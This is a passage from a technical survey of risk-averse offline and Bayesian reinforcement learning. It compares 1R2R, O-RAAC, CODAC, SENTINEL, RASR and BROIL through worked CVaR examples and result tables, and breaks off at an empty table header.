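His thesis suggests dropping the shared budget as one way to handle larger problems. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, do this for offline reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and keeps the five that are most accurate on held-out data. Each network outputs a normal distribution, and the five together serve as the averaged model. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

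1. Start from a state in the dataset and let the current policy choose an action.
2. Draw ten candidate next states from the averaged model.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated value and shift probability towards the worst ones.
4. Draw one candidate from the changed distribution, add the transition to a synthetic dataset, and continue for one or five steps.
5. Train the policy and its value function on equal parts of real and synthetic data.

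With CVaR at α = 0.7, the seven worst candidates each get probability 1/7 and the three best get zero. Candidates vary widely if the networks disagree or if they all predict a lot of noise. Dropping the best ones lowers the estimated value in both cases, so the policy learns to avoid unfamiliar and noisy actions. The value function predicts only a mean, so 1R2R needs no distributional critic.

This stepwise measure differs from the CVaR of the total return. Suppose the van makes two trips on the icy road and α = 0.05. Each trip has a CVaR of −90, so the stepwise value is −180, even though two accidents occur in only one episode in 400. The CVaR of the total return is −85. The values differ because the stepwise adversary gets a new budget for each trip, whereas the adversary for the total return has to divide one budget between both trips.

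The difference grows quickly with the number of steps. At α = 0.9, a single step can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely, but a hundred steps can make a sequence of outcomes up to about 38,000 times as likely. The CVaR of the whole return at α = 0.1 can make a sequence at most ten times as likely. This is why 1R2R can be very cautious even at values of α that look mild.

A stepwise measure discourages uncertain actions at every step and doesn't require tracking a budget. But, as Rigter and colleagues acknowledge, it's hard to interpret and can be overly conservative. They judged 1R2R by the CVaR of the whole return at α = 0.1, and chose its stepwise level from 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 by testing the resulting policies in the actual environment. Someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't run those tests, and the objective doesn't show which stepwise level would give the caution they want.

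1R2R also freezes the averaged model, since an offline agent collects no new data. It draws new candidates from the ensemble at each step, so an error that would persist for the whole episode looks like independent noise. The adversary partly compensates by favouring bad candidates at each step.

### Two methods with a separate restraint

Earlier risk-sensitive offline methods combine a distributional critic with a separate restraint on unfamiliar actions. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced O-RAAC, which applies this restraint to the policy. One network imitates the policy that collected the data and proposes an action. A second network can adjust that action by a limited amount to increase the CVaR estimated by the critic. The agent therefore stays close to recorded behaviour even if the critic predicts a high return for unfamiliar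 actions.

The restraint was essential in a test on a simulated hopping robot. With data from a partly trained policy, O-RAAC reached a CVaR of 1,416 at α = 0.1. Without the imitation network, it reached 71, far below the 674 of the policy that collected the data.

The same design without imitation had worked when the agent could collect its own data. In a small driving task with random penalties for speeding, the agent kept to the speed limit and reached a CVaR of 48, compared with 15.6 for a risk-neutral agent. Maximising a critic's CVaR can therefore reduce the risk from random outcomes, but it doesn't stop an offline agent from choosing actions the critic wasn't trained on.

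CODAC, which *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced, restrains the critic instead. During training it picks a random quantile level and adds a penalty based on

log Σₐ exp(q(s, a)) − average quantile of the recorded action,

where q(s, a) is the predicted return at that level. The first term is close to the highest prediction for any action. If the critic predicts 5 at every level for the recorded action and 10 for an unrecorded one, the difference is about 5.007. Training then lowers the prediction for the unrecorded action and raises the other. Since the level is random, this affects the whole distribution, including the tail that CVaR uses.

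*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) later tested CODAC's penalty in a scheduling agent that maximises a mean. It replaced the agent's penalty on mean values with CODAC's and left the rest unchanged. Performance did not improve, and the strongest penalty made performance much worse and training less stable. The test has little bearing on CODAC's original purpose, because an agent that maximises a mean does not need an accurate estimate of the tail.

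### Head-to-head results

Rigter and colleagues compared the three methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets from simulated robots. The original tasks are deterministic, so the score is the mean return, scaled to 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert. The table shows the results for data from a partly trained policy.

| Robot | 1R2R | CODAC | O-RAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.5 | 62.8 | 38.5 |
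| Hopper | 80.2 | 63.9 | 29.6 |
| Walker2D | 63.9 | 84.0 | 45.5 |

RAMBO, a risk-neutral method by the same researchers, scored higher than 1R2R on all three. It trains its model to predict low values while still fitting the data, which is another way to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions.

The stochastic tasks test risk aversion more directly. In one, the agent has to exchange a sum of money at a fluctuating rate before a deadline. In another, it chooses drug doses for a simulated HIV patient whose response varies. The rest apply random forces to the robot in Hopper and Walker2D.

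The next table gives the CVaR of the whole return at α = 0.1 and includes two methods that maximise the mean return, CQL and TD3+BC. CQL lowers the predicted mean return of unfamiliar actions, much as CODAC lowers their whole predicted distributions, and TD3+BC penalises departures from recorded actions. Each robot row averages the published scores over two robots and two noise levels. "Replay" data include everything recorded while the partly trained policy was learning, and "mixed" data add episodes from an expert.

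| Task | 1R2R | CODAC | O-RAAC | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 64.0 | 67.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 27.0 |
| HIV treatment | 53.9 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 27.2 | 35.8 |
| Robots, partly trained | 31.2 | 32.4 | 13.2 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Robots, replay | 42.9 | 34.4 | 7.0 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Robots, mixed | 36.6 | 36.5 | 10.7 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

Rigter and colleagues conclude that 1R2R considerably outperforms both earlier risk-sensitive methods. This is clearly true for O-RAAC, but the comparison with CODAC is much closer. 1R2R is well ahead of CODAC on HIV treatment and the replay data, and about level elsewhere. Each score comes from only five training runs, and individual robot results often vary by ten points or more between runs.

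The two mean-maximising methods had by far the best worst-case results on the mixed data. Rigter and colleagues attribute this to the data, since model-based methods tend to do less well on mixtures of different behaviours. An episode also ends when the robot falls, so learning to stay upright improves both the mean and the tail, and general competence can matter more than risk aversion in a robot task.

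Currency exchange is a better test because the two goals conflict. TD3+BC had a mean of 100.4 and a CVaR of 27.0 there, while 1R2R had a mean of 78.8 and a CVaR of 64.0. On HIV treatment, RAMBO reached a CVaR of 52.5 even though it is not averse to risk from chance, so most of 1R2R's lead over the other methods in the table may come from something else, such as learning a model.

O-RAAC's poor scores are hard to reconcile with its original paper, where it had a higher CVaR than every competing method on all six robot datasets. The two sets of tests add noise differently. Armengol Urpí and colleagues subtracted random penalties when the robot moved too fast or leaned too far, so the agent could avoid the noise by changing its behaviour. In Rigter and colleagues' tests, random forces pushed the robot whatever it did. Rigter and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to learn an accurate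 return distribution from fixed, very noisy data.

### How noise hides ignorance

A pooled measure responds weakly to ignorance when there is a lot of noise. Rigter and colleagues derive a formula that makes this precise, although they use it to show that the penalty increases with both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose every model predicts a normally distributed next state with standard deviation σ_A, and the models' means are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E. If a state's value increases in a straight line with slope 1, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is the mean minus

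1.755 × √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

The table shows what an ignorance of σ_E = 1 adds to this penalty at different noise levels.

| Noise σ_A | Penalty without ignorance | Penalty with σ_E = 1 | Cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.755 | 1.755 |
| 1 | 1.755 | 2.482 | 0.727 |
| 3 | 5.265 | 5.550 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 17.550 | 17.638 | 0.088 |

The penalty for the same epistemic uncertainty is about a sixth as large at a noise level of 3 as it is without noise. Changing α changes the factor of 1.755 but not this ratio, so a more cautious α doesn't remove the effect.

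This can lead an agent to choose actions that its data covers poorly. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar action both have a noise level of 3, and the unfamiliar one also has an ignorance of 1. The agent chooses the unfamiliar action if its predicted mean is 0.3 higher. If neither action had noise, the predicted mean would have to be 1.755 higher. A planner that compares many unfamiliar actions will often find one whose mean the model overestimates by 0.3.

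For a single decision, the small penalty is correct if the weights are right, because the noise already makes very bad outcomes likely and a little ignorance hardly changes the tail. This changes when the agent repeats the action many times, because the noise averages out but ignorance about the mean does not.

If the agent takes the unfamiliar action 100 times, noise contributes a standard deviation of 30 to the total reward and ignorance contributes 100. The CVaR of the total then includes a penalty for ignorance of about 131, or 1.31 per repetition. A measure over the whole return, with the unknown model held fixed throughout the episode, would capture most of the ignorance that a single-step measure misses. 1R2R computes its penalty one step at a time, so the penalty for ignorance stays at 0.285 per step however long the episode lasts.

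The restraints in O-RAAC and CODAC don't have this problem, because they are separate from the risk measure. O-RAAC's limit on how far an action may depart from the proposed one is the same in quiet and noisy environments. The drawback is that neither method measures epistemic uncertainty, and O-RAAC also stays close to recorded behaviour even where the data would support something better.

The formula's normal distributions also describe rare accidents poorly. A normal distribution fitted to the returns on the icy road has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 21.8. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is about −40, whereas the true value is −90. Since each of 1R2R's networks outputs a normal distribution, Rigter and colleagues consider their implementation unsuitable for environments where an action can lead to several distinct outcomes.

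### Is risk aversion enough to stay near the data?

Rigter and colleagues claim that risk aversion alone can keep an offline policy near its data. Their best evidence is that when they removed the reweighting, leaving an ordinary model-based agent, training diverged for Hopper and Walker2D on deterministic data from a random policy. Training also diverged on these two datasets when they used a single network instead of an ensemble, which suggests that disagreement between the networks helped keep training stable.

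The other results are less uniform. On the deterministic replay data, 1R2R with another risk measure, the Wang measure, scored 93.2 on Hopper, and the agent without reweighting scored 55.3. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the agent without reweighting did slightly better. With random forces, removing the reweighting caused training to diverge on three of the twelve datasets and lowered the CVaR on eight others.

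In currency exchange, removing the reweighting cut the CVaR from 64.0 to 31.4, while replacing the ensemble with one network only lowered it to 61.3. In HIV treatment, replacing the ensemble lowered the CVaR from 53.9 to 47.3, with large differences between runs. Most of the benefit in currency exchange therefore came from caution about aleatoric uncertainty. The experiment can't show whether epistemic uncertainty mattered little there because the dataset covered the task well, or whether noise hid its effect.

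The word "alone" is also questionable, because half of 1R2R's training data are real transitions without any reweighting. On six noisy Walker2D datasets, the average CVaR was 28.5 with the real data and 7.2 without them. Rigter and colleagues think the real data correct errors in the model. If so, the pooled measure did not protect enough against those errors by itself, even though training without the real data is closer to the objective they set out to optimise.

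More computation did not close the gap. Using an ensemble of fifteen networks instead of five lowered the average on the same datasets to 23.6, and drawing fifty candidates instead of ten gave 26.3. The better estimate of epistemic uncertainty that a larger ensemble might provide has little effect if the formula gives it little weight.

Risk aversion is therefore a useful restraint in deterministic environments, where disagreement between the models accounts for most of the spread in their predictions. In noisy environments, the results support combining it with real data or an explicit limit on unfamiliar actions. Rigter and colleagues also suggest using a nested risk measure, with separate levels of caution for chance and ignorance, when the estimates of the two are not equally reliable.

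## Separate risk measures for chance and for ignorance

A pooled risk measure has a single level of caution, and noise can mask the effect of ignorance on it. A nested risk measure has one level for chance and another for ignorance. The agent first computes the CVaR of the return within each plausible model, at level α. It then computes the CVaR of these values across the models, at level β, weighting each model by its posterior probability.

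*A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) presents the general form, which uses an inner risk measure for outcomes and an outer one for the distributions they might come from. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) applies it to sequential decisions, using the posterior in the outer risk measure.

Setting β = 1 turns the outer CVaR into an ordinary average, so the agent is cautious about chance but neutral to ignorance about the tail. It values a road with a known CVaR of −9 the same as one whose CVaR is either 0 or −90 and averages −9. Setting α = 1 instead gives the CVaR of the model means, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis call Bayesian epistemic CVaR.

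### One gamble under six objectives

Suppose the van can take a mountain road, where a safe trip has a return of 10 and a trip that ends in the ditch has a return of −90. The driver gives weight 0.9 to model A, in which 1% of trips end in the ditch, and 0.1 to model B, in which 20% do. The driver can also cancel the delivery for a guaranteed return of −15.

Model A has a mean of 9 and model B has a mean of −10. The CVaR at level 0.1 is 0 in A, where accidents make up a tenth of the worst 10% of trips, and −90 in B, where all of the worst 10% are accidents. In the averaged model, the chance of an accident is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029.

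| Objective | Calculation | Value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−10) | 7.1 | Drive |
| Plug-in CVaR on model A | (0.01 × (−90) + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 | 0 | Drive |
| Average of the CVaRs | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−90) | −9 | Drive |
| CVaR of the model means | B fills the worst tenth of the weight | −10 | Drive |
| Pooled CVaR | (0.029 × (−90) + 0.071 × 10) / 0.1 | −19 | Cancel |
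| Nested CVaR | B fills the worst tenth of the weight | −90 | Cancel |

The driver cancels only under the pooled and nested objectives. The average of the CVaRs penalizes risk from chance, and the CVaR of the model means penalizes risk from ignorance, but neither value is low enough to make the driver cancel. The nested objective is so extreme that an agent using it would accept a certain return of −89 to avoid a 2.9% chance of −90.

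### Why averaging is milder than pooling

The dual form shows why the pooled CVaR can never exceed the average of the CVaRs. The pooled adversary can reweight both the models and the outcomes within each model, as long as the combined factor is at most 1/α. The adversary for the average of the CVaRs can reweight only the outcomes within each model, also by a factor of at most 1/α. The pooled adversary can make all the same changes, so it can push the expected return at least as low.

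*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) instead gives a short proof using the threshold formula for CVaR. It works with losses, so its inequality is reversed. Pooled CVaR must use one threshold for all models, while the average of the CVaRs can use a different threshold for each.

The best shared threshold on the mountain road is 10. At that threshold, the formula gives 0 for model A and 10 − 20/0.1 = −190 for model B, so the weighted average is −19. Model B's own best threshold is −90, which gives it a value of −90 and raises the average to −9. The two measures are equal only if a single threshold is best for every model.

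Besbes and Rieger study a different kind of outer uncertainty, the random training sample from which a policy picks its action. In one of their examples, one action always loses 1, and another loses 2 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Both actions' returns have a CVaR of −1 at level 0.5. A policy that chooses between them according to its first training observation has a combined CVaR of −1.25, even though neither action is a mistake. In their numerical examples, this gap made up about 74% to 97% of a standard policy's shortfall against a decision-maker who knew the true distribution. Averaging risk over training runs can therefore leave out most of the risk that comes from learning.

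### How two levels multiply

In nested CVaR, the adversary may multiply the weight of each model by up to 1/β and the probability of each outcome within a model by up to 1/α. The joint probability of a model and an outcome therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/(αβ). A pooled adversary at level αβ could make any of these changes, so nested CVaR at levels α and β is never lower than pooled CVaR at level αβ.

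Two levels of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, so a measure that appears to cover the worst tenth of outcomes can be as severe as one that covers the worst hundredth. The table shows this for the mountain road.

| Both nested levels | Nested CVaR | Pooled CVaR at the same level | Pooled CVaR at the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.3 | −14.4 | 0.3 | −22.2 |
| 0.2 | −42.5 | −4.5 | −62.5 |
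| 0.1 | −90 | −19 | −90 |

When both levels are 0.2, the nested value is as low as a pooled CVaR at level 0.055. When both are 0.1, it reaches the limit that the inequality allows. The driver's decision also changes over a small range, from driving when both levels are 0.3 to cancelling when both are 0.2.

Nested CVaR is not always lower than pooled CVaR at the same level. Suppose that in model A, with weight 0.9, 2% of trips end in the ditch, while in model B, with weight 0.1, the road is closed and the van always turns back, with a return of −20. At level 0.1 the CVaR is −10 in A and −20 in B. The outer layer of the nested measure keeps only model B, so the nested value is −20 and leaves out the accidents in A. The worst tenth of all trips under the averaged model includes those accidents and most of the closures, so the pooled CVaR is −32.6.

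*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) also found that a CVaR applied twice over two time periods is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound on a CVaR applied once at the same level.

### SENTINEL and composite risk

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, brought the nested measure to deep reinforcement learning under the name composite risk. Their main theorem is that composite risk is coherent whenever both of its layers are. For returns, a coherent measure has four properties:

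- If one return is never lower than another, its value is never lower either.
- Adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to the value.
- Doubling the return doubles the value.
- The value of a sum of returns is at least the sum of their values, so diversification never counts as a risk.

The proof applies each property first within the models and then across them. For example, doubling every return doubles each model's CVaR, which doubles the outer CVaR. Variance isn't coherent, because it quadruples when every return doubles.

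#### The claim about additive risk

Eriksson and colleagues compare composite risk with additive risk, a weighted sum of a term for chance and a term for ignorance. They claim that additive risk is the special case of composite risk in which the outer measure is an ordinary average.

This claim depends on an unusual definition of aleatory risk as the average of the CVaRs minus the pooled CVaR. Adding the pooled CVaR back therefore leaves the average. On the mountain road, the aleatory risk is −9 − (−19) = 10, and 10 + (−19) = −9. But for a fully known road, the average and the pooled CVaR are equal, so under this definition its aleatory risk would be zero however icy it was. The result doesn't cover sums with a separate penalty for disagreement between models. Those sums do respond to ignorance.

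The direction of the inequality depends on whether risk is measured on losses or returns. In the theorem, composite risk is at least as large as additive risk. The proof takes the worst case as a maximum, so a higher number means more risk, as with losses. The agent maximises the lower tail of its returns, and for returns the inequality reverses, so nested CVaR is never higher than the average of the CVaRs. In the example, they are −90 and −9 respectively.

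In a small test with a mixture of 100 normal distributions, composite risk came closer than additive risk to the CVaR of the whole mixture. Eriksson and colleagues take this as evidence that composite risk measures total risk more accurately. But the CVaR of the mixture is the pooled CVaR, and on the mountain road the average of the CVaRs differs from it by 10, while the nested value differs from it by 71. To use the pooled CVaR, an agent can compute it directly from the mixture.

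#### The ensemble and its weights

The algorithm, SENTINEL-K, trains K critics of the C51 type. The experiments mostly used four.

1. Each recorded transition enters each critic's training set with probability one third, so the critics learn from different data.
2. For every action, each critic computes the CVaR of its predicted return distribution.
3. The algorithm weights the critics and computes the outer CVaR across their values.
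4. The agent takes the action with the highest result.

The same rule selects the next action in the Bellman target, so the critics learn the returns of the cautious policy. This avoids the mismatch that arises when an agent trains for the mean and then acts by CVaR.

The weights depend on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's average distribution and each critic's own. According to the text, critics far from the average should count less, but the printed formula gives them more weight. In the paper's own example, three critics with divergences of 0.48, 0.92 and 0.74 get weights of 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34. The formula may be a misprint. But if it were corrected to match the text, a single critic that predicts crashes would lose weight because it is far from the average, even though an outer CVaR is meant to give such predictions more weight.

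In a pole-balancing test, Eriksson and colleagues set both levels to 0.25. With four equally weighted critics, an outer CVaR at this level is the lowest of the four values. The pole fell less often when the weights were moderately unequal than when they were nearly equal or heavily concentrated on one critic.

#### Results on the highway

The main test was a simulated five-lane highway with ten other cars. Episodes ended after a crash or 40 time steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs of 100,000 steps each, with standard errors for the crashes. VDQN is another distributional agent.

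| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at 0.25 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDQN, risk-neutral | 23.3 | 14.3 | 1,252 ± 170 |
| VDQN with CVaR | 24.4 | 16.6 | 871 ± 171 |
| UA-DQN | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 ± 14 |
| C51, risk-neutral | 26.0 | 19.5 | 840 ± 150 |
| SENTINEL-4, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 ± 100 |
| SENTINEL-4, additive | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 ± 128 |
| SENTINEL-4, nested | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 ± 44 |

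The nested agent crashed about a third as often as UA-DQN and had the best mean and tail performance. The additive version crashed about as often as the risk-neutral ensemble, so caution about chance alone made no visible difference. The additive and nested versions differ in the outer CVaR, and crashes fell by almost half when it was added.

The improvement may come from more caution overall rather than from separating chance and ignorance. Comparing the nested agent with an average of CVaRs at a lower level, or with a pooled CVaR over the same ensemble, would have tested this, but the paper makes neither comparison. The task also has little conflict between safety and average return, because its reward penalises unsafe driving. SENTINEL-4 also needs more computation, taking about ten hours per run compared with just under four for UA-DQN.

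### RASR, where nesting and pooling agree

Soft-robust methods weight the plausible models instead of preparing only for the worst one, but they usually account for the risk from ignorance and not from chance. In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) object to this neutrality to chance and also apply a risk measure within the models.

Their first choice is the entropic risk, which at level λ is

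−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λZ)].

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis applied the same formula to the models' mean returns, while RASR applies it to the returns themselves. Unlike CVaR, entropic risk has the same value whether it is nested or pooled, as long as both layers use the same λ. If R(M) is the entropic risk within model M, then exp(−λR(M)) equals the average of exp(−λZ) in that model, and averaging over the models gives the average of exp(−λZ) over all outcomes.

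On the mountain road with λ = 0.05, the entropic risk is −8.1 in model A and −58.3 in model B. Combining these two values with the same formula gives −23.3, the same result as applying the formula once to the averaged model. Nesting with the same λ therefore adds no caution, and a single λ controls the agent's caution toward both chance and ignorance. If the two layers use different values of λ, the nested result no longer equals the result from the averaged model.

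Entropic risk isn't coherent, because doubling the returns has the same effect on caution as doubling λ. RASR uses this property to handle discounting by setting the risk level to λγᵗ at step t, which makes the agent less cautious about later rewards. Dynamic programming can then find the exact optimum when the number of steps is finite. The best policy needs no randomness, but it can change over time even in a task that never ends.

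Hau and colleagues use the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which, unlike the entropic risk, scales with the returns. EVaR at tail level α is the largest value over λ of the entropic risk minus log(1/α)/λ. It is never higher than the CVaR at the same level. EVaR gives different results when nested and when pooled, so RASR applies it once, to chance and ignorance together. The algorithm solves the entropic problem for a grid of λ values and keeps the best policy.

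Hau and colleagues tested RASR on three small problems. River-swim involves little ignorance, but that ignorance strongly affects the return. The population problem involves a lot of ignorance with little effect on the return, and the inventory problem combines both features. The table gives the EVaR of each policy's return at tail level 0.01.

| Objective | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
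| RASR, pooled EVaR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Entropic risk of the model means | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| CVaR of the model means | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| CVaR under the averaged model | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| Mean under the averaged model | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

Objectives that account only for ignorance were too cautious in the population problem, where even maximising the mean did better. RASR came first on all three problems, partly because the methods were ranked by EVaR, which RASR optimises. But Hau and colleagues report that it also beat the other methods on CVaR and quantiles.

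A more serious limitation is that RASR draws a new model independently at every step. Ignorance then behaves like chance, and the problem reduces to ordinary risk aversion under the averaged model. RASR therefore underestimates the risk of repeated accidents when the same unknown model applies throughout, as does a planner with a frozen average. Hau and colleagues chose independent draws because this makes optimisation easier, and left fixed models to later work.

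### The case for two settings

Separate levels prevent noise from hiding ignorance. With normally distributed noise σ_A and ignorance σ_E, the nested CVaR at levels of 0.1 is the overall mean minus

1.755 × σ_A + 1.755 × σ_E.

Under the nested measure, ignorance of σ_E = 1 adds 1.755 to the penalty at any noise level. Under the pooled measure, the same ignorance adds only 0.285 when σ_A = 3. Changing β changes the second factor of 1.755 but not the first. In this case the nested measure is a weighted sum of two penalties, one for chance and one for ignorance, and its outer layer still penalizes ignorance. This is another reason to read SENTINEL's claim about additive risk narrowly.

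Two levels also let a person distrust the model weights without changing how they treat known odds. The weights often come from a prior that nobody can check, but the accident rate on a road with good records is well established. A driver who is unsure whether model B deserves a weight of 0.05 or 0.1 can lower β and leave α as it is. Löhr and colleagues give similar reasons for using separate parameters for the outcome tail and the credal set.

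Caution about ignorance also fades as data arrive. Suppose other drivers report safe trips on the mountain road. With all levels at 0.1, the pooled CVaR rises above −15 after two safe trips and the nested CVaR after nine. If model A is correct, both eventually approach its CVaR of 0. The nested agent needs more evidence before it accepts the road, but it will accept it once others have collected that evidence.

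### Excessive caution and the choice of levels

The main objection to nesting is that it is too cautious. On the mountain road at levels of 0.1, it gives −90 for any weight on model B of at least 0.1, the same value as if B were certain. But the chance of an accident rises from 2.9% at a weight of 0.1 to 20% at a weight of 1. A driver who trusts the weights and will make the trip only once has little reason to ignore that difference.

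The nested CVaR also depends on how the driver describes the uncertainty. If 2.9% is a known accident rate, there is only one model and the nested CVaR is −19. If the road is either always safe or always dangerous, with a weight of 0.029 on dangerous, all the uncertainty is ignorance and the nested CVaR is again −19. Of the three descriptions, only the one that mixes chance and ignorance gives −90. The probability of an accident on a single trip and the pooled CVaR are the same in all three cases.

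It is not always clear whether an uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. Hidden ice could count as chance if it comes and goes between trips, or as ignorance if it stays in place and a survey could find it. This distinction affects the risk of repeated trips, so a measure that responds to it can be useful. But someone has to decide how to classify the uncertainty, and two reasonable people who classify it differently could get very different values from the same data.

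Researchers also use "nested" for stepwise risk measures like the one in 1R2R, where caution grows with the number of steps. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent with such a measure and α = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that these measures can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. Nesting over models uses two layers however long the episode is, so it avoids the growth in caution. An agent that nests over both models and time steps would have both the growth in caution and the dependence on reward order.

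There is no agreed way to set the two levels. A single CVaR level is the share of worst returns to average over, and researchers can check the result against recorded returns. They can't check the level for ignorance this way, because only one model is true and they can't use recorded data to identify a worst tenth of models.

The inequality for the product suggests fixing an acceptable pooled level and choosing α and β so that they multiply to it. The nested measure is then never more pessimistic than the pooled one. For small levels, *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* finds that the closest match of this kind sets both α and β to the square root of the pooled level, which is 0.316 for a pooled level of 0.1.

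| Level within models α | Level across models β | Nested CVaR on the mountain road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −14 |
| 0.316 | 0.316 | −12.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −11 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −10 |

The lowest value any such pair can give this road is −14, at α = 0.2 and β = 0.5. An agent using any of these pairs would therefore take the road rather than cancel for −15, whereas an agent using the pooled CVaR at level 0.1, which is −19, would cancel. A rule meant to prevent excessive caution can thus make the agent less cautious than the single pooled measure would.

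## When the reward or cost function is itself learned

In every example so far, the driver knew that an accident meant −90, so the pooled and nested measures only had to account for uncertainty about how often the van ends up in the ditch. In many applications nobody can write the reward down, so developers fit a reward or cost model to human judgements or incident records and train the agent on its scores. The agent may then be uncertain about both how likely an outcome is and how bad it is.

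Suppose the van's cost model is learned from incident reports and is used to predict the cost of a shortcut through a schoolyard. No van has driven there, so there are no reports, and the model predicts a cost of 1, as it does for other paved yards. The true cost is 100. Each delivery earns 10, and the van takes the shortcut on one trip in five, when the main road is closed.

In 10,000 simulated episodes, about 2,000 return 9 and the rest return 10. The CVaR is 9 at every α up to 0.2 and rises to only 9.8 at α = 1. With the true cost, those 2,000 episodes would return −90, the mean would be −10, and the CVaR would be −90 at every α up to 0.2.

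A distributional critic trained on these episodes can predict the distribution of the cost model's scores perfectly and still miss the danger, because those scores hardly vary. Unlike an unseen hazard, the schoolyard is already in the sample 2,000 times with the wrong score, so even a million episodes would give the same CVaR. The adversary in CVaR's dual form can only reweight the returns in the sample, and the lowest of those is 9. An ensemble of critics would also agree on the 9, because all its members train on the same scores. Only information from outside the simulation can reveal the error, such as one person's judgement of a drive through the schoolyard.

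### A posterior over reward functions

In imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations instead of a given reward. It can infer a reward function that explains them, but usually many reward functions fit equally well. Bayesian methods keep all the candidates and weight each by how well it explains the demonstrations.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR across this posterior. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy π that maximises

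λ E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ρ(π, R)].

Here R is the unknown reward function and ρ(π, R) is the mean return of policy π under R. The trade-off parameter λ ranges from 0, where the agent maximises only the CVaR, to 1, where it maximises only the average of ρ(π, R) over the posterior.

Suppose the posterior probability is 0.95 that the schoolyard cost is 1 and 0.05 that it is 100. The van's mean return is 9.8 in the first case and −10 in the second. The weighted average of these returns is 8.81, and their CVaR at α = 0.1 is −0.1. If the van could instead wait for the main road to open and receive a guaranteed return of 7, BROIL would select waiting at any λ below about 0.8.

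BROIL is risk-neutral toward aleatoric uncertainty, like the other objectives that are sensitive only to epistemic uncertainty. The −90 from a drive through the schoolyard counts only as part of a mean of −10. A nested CVaR with both levels at 0.1 would give −40.5, because it also emphasizes the worst trips under each reward function.

Ignorance about rewards is easier to handle than ignorance about transition probabilities. A policy's mean return is the sum of the rewards at all state-action pairs, each weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. These visit frequencies don't depend on the reward function, so the agent can evaluate one set of them under thousands of candidate reward functions. Brown and colleagues use this to turn BROIL into a linear programme, which is solvable in polynomial time. This avoids the state-by-state adversary of robust Markov decision processes.

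They tested it on a machine-replacement problem in which leaving a part in place usually costs little, but may cost a great deal once the machine is old. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.01, the agent with λ = 1 never replaced the part. The agent with λ = 0 always replaced it in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before. Intermediate values of λ produced a slightly lower mean return but a much better CVaR.

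Replacing the part only sometimes is a way of hedging. Suppose one road has a high loss under one reward function and another road has a high loss under a second. Alternating between them halves the worst-case mean loss, but each trip still risks the full loss, so this hedge is less useful to someone who cares about single episodes.

In a second test, the agent saw one demonstration that crossed white cells and avoided red ones, and then had to act in a corner the demonstration never reached. With λ = 1, the agent took a shortcut through the red cells. With λ = 0, it still crossed one red cell, because white cells might be costly too and the detour crossed many of them. A variant that measures the agent's return relative to the demonstrator's return avoided red cells completely at low λ. The agent's behavior therefore depended on the choice of baseline as well as the degree of caution. Brown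 and colleagues warn that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

### PG-BROIL and a region no demonstration covered

The linear programme requires known transition probabilities and a finite list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) introduced PG-BROIL, which trains a neural network policy on the same objective without either requirement.

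At each update, the algorithm runs the current policy and scores the same episodes under every sampled reward function. This gives a mean return vᵢ for each one. It then finds the threshold σ that maximises the threshold formula for CVaR, and weights the policy gradient for reward function i by

P(rᵢ) × (λ + (1 − λ)/α) if vᵢ ≤ σ, and by P(rᵢ) × λ otherwise.

The policy therefore improves fastest under the reward functions under which it currently performs poorly. Scoring takes more computation, but the agent needs no extra episodes. Training can become unstable when λ is close to 0. In one navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

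One test closely resembles the schoolyard. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target, and the researchers gave the agent five preferences between pairs of demonstrations. None of the demonstrations entered a certain region of the table, so the posterior ranged from a large bonus to a large penalty for entering it. During testing, this region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. In another task, TrashBot, the researchers gave a robot three such preferences, from which it had to learn to collect litter and stay out of a border area.

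| Method | What it optimises | Arm: steps in unfamiliar region | Arm: steps at target | TrashBot: pieces collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
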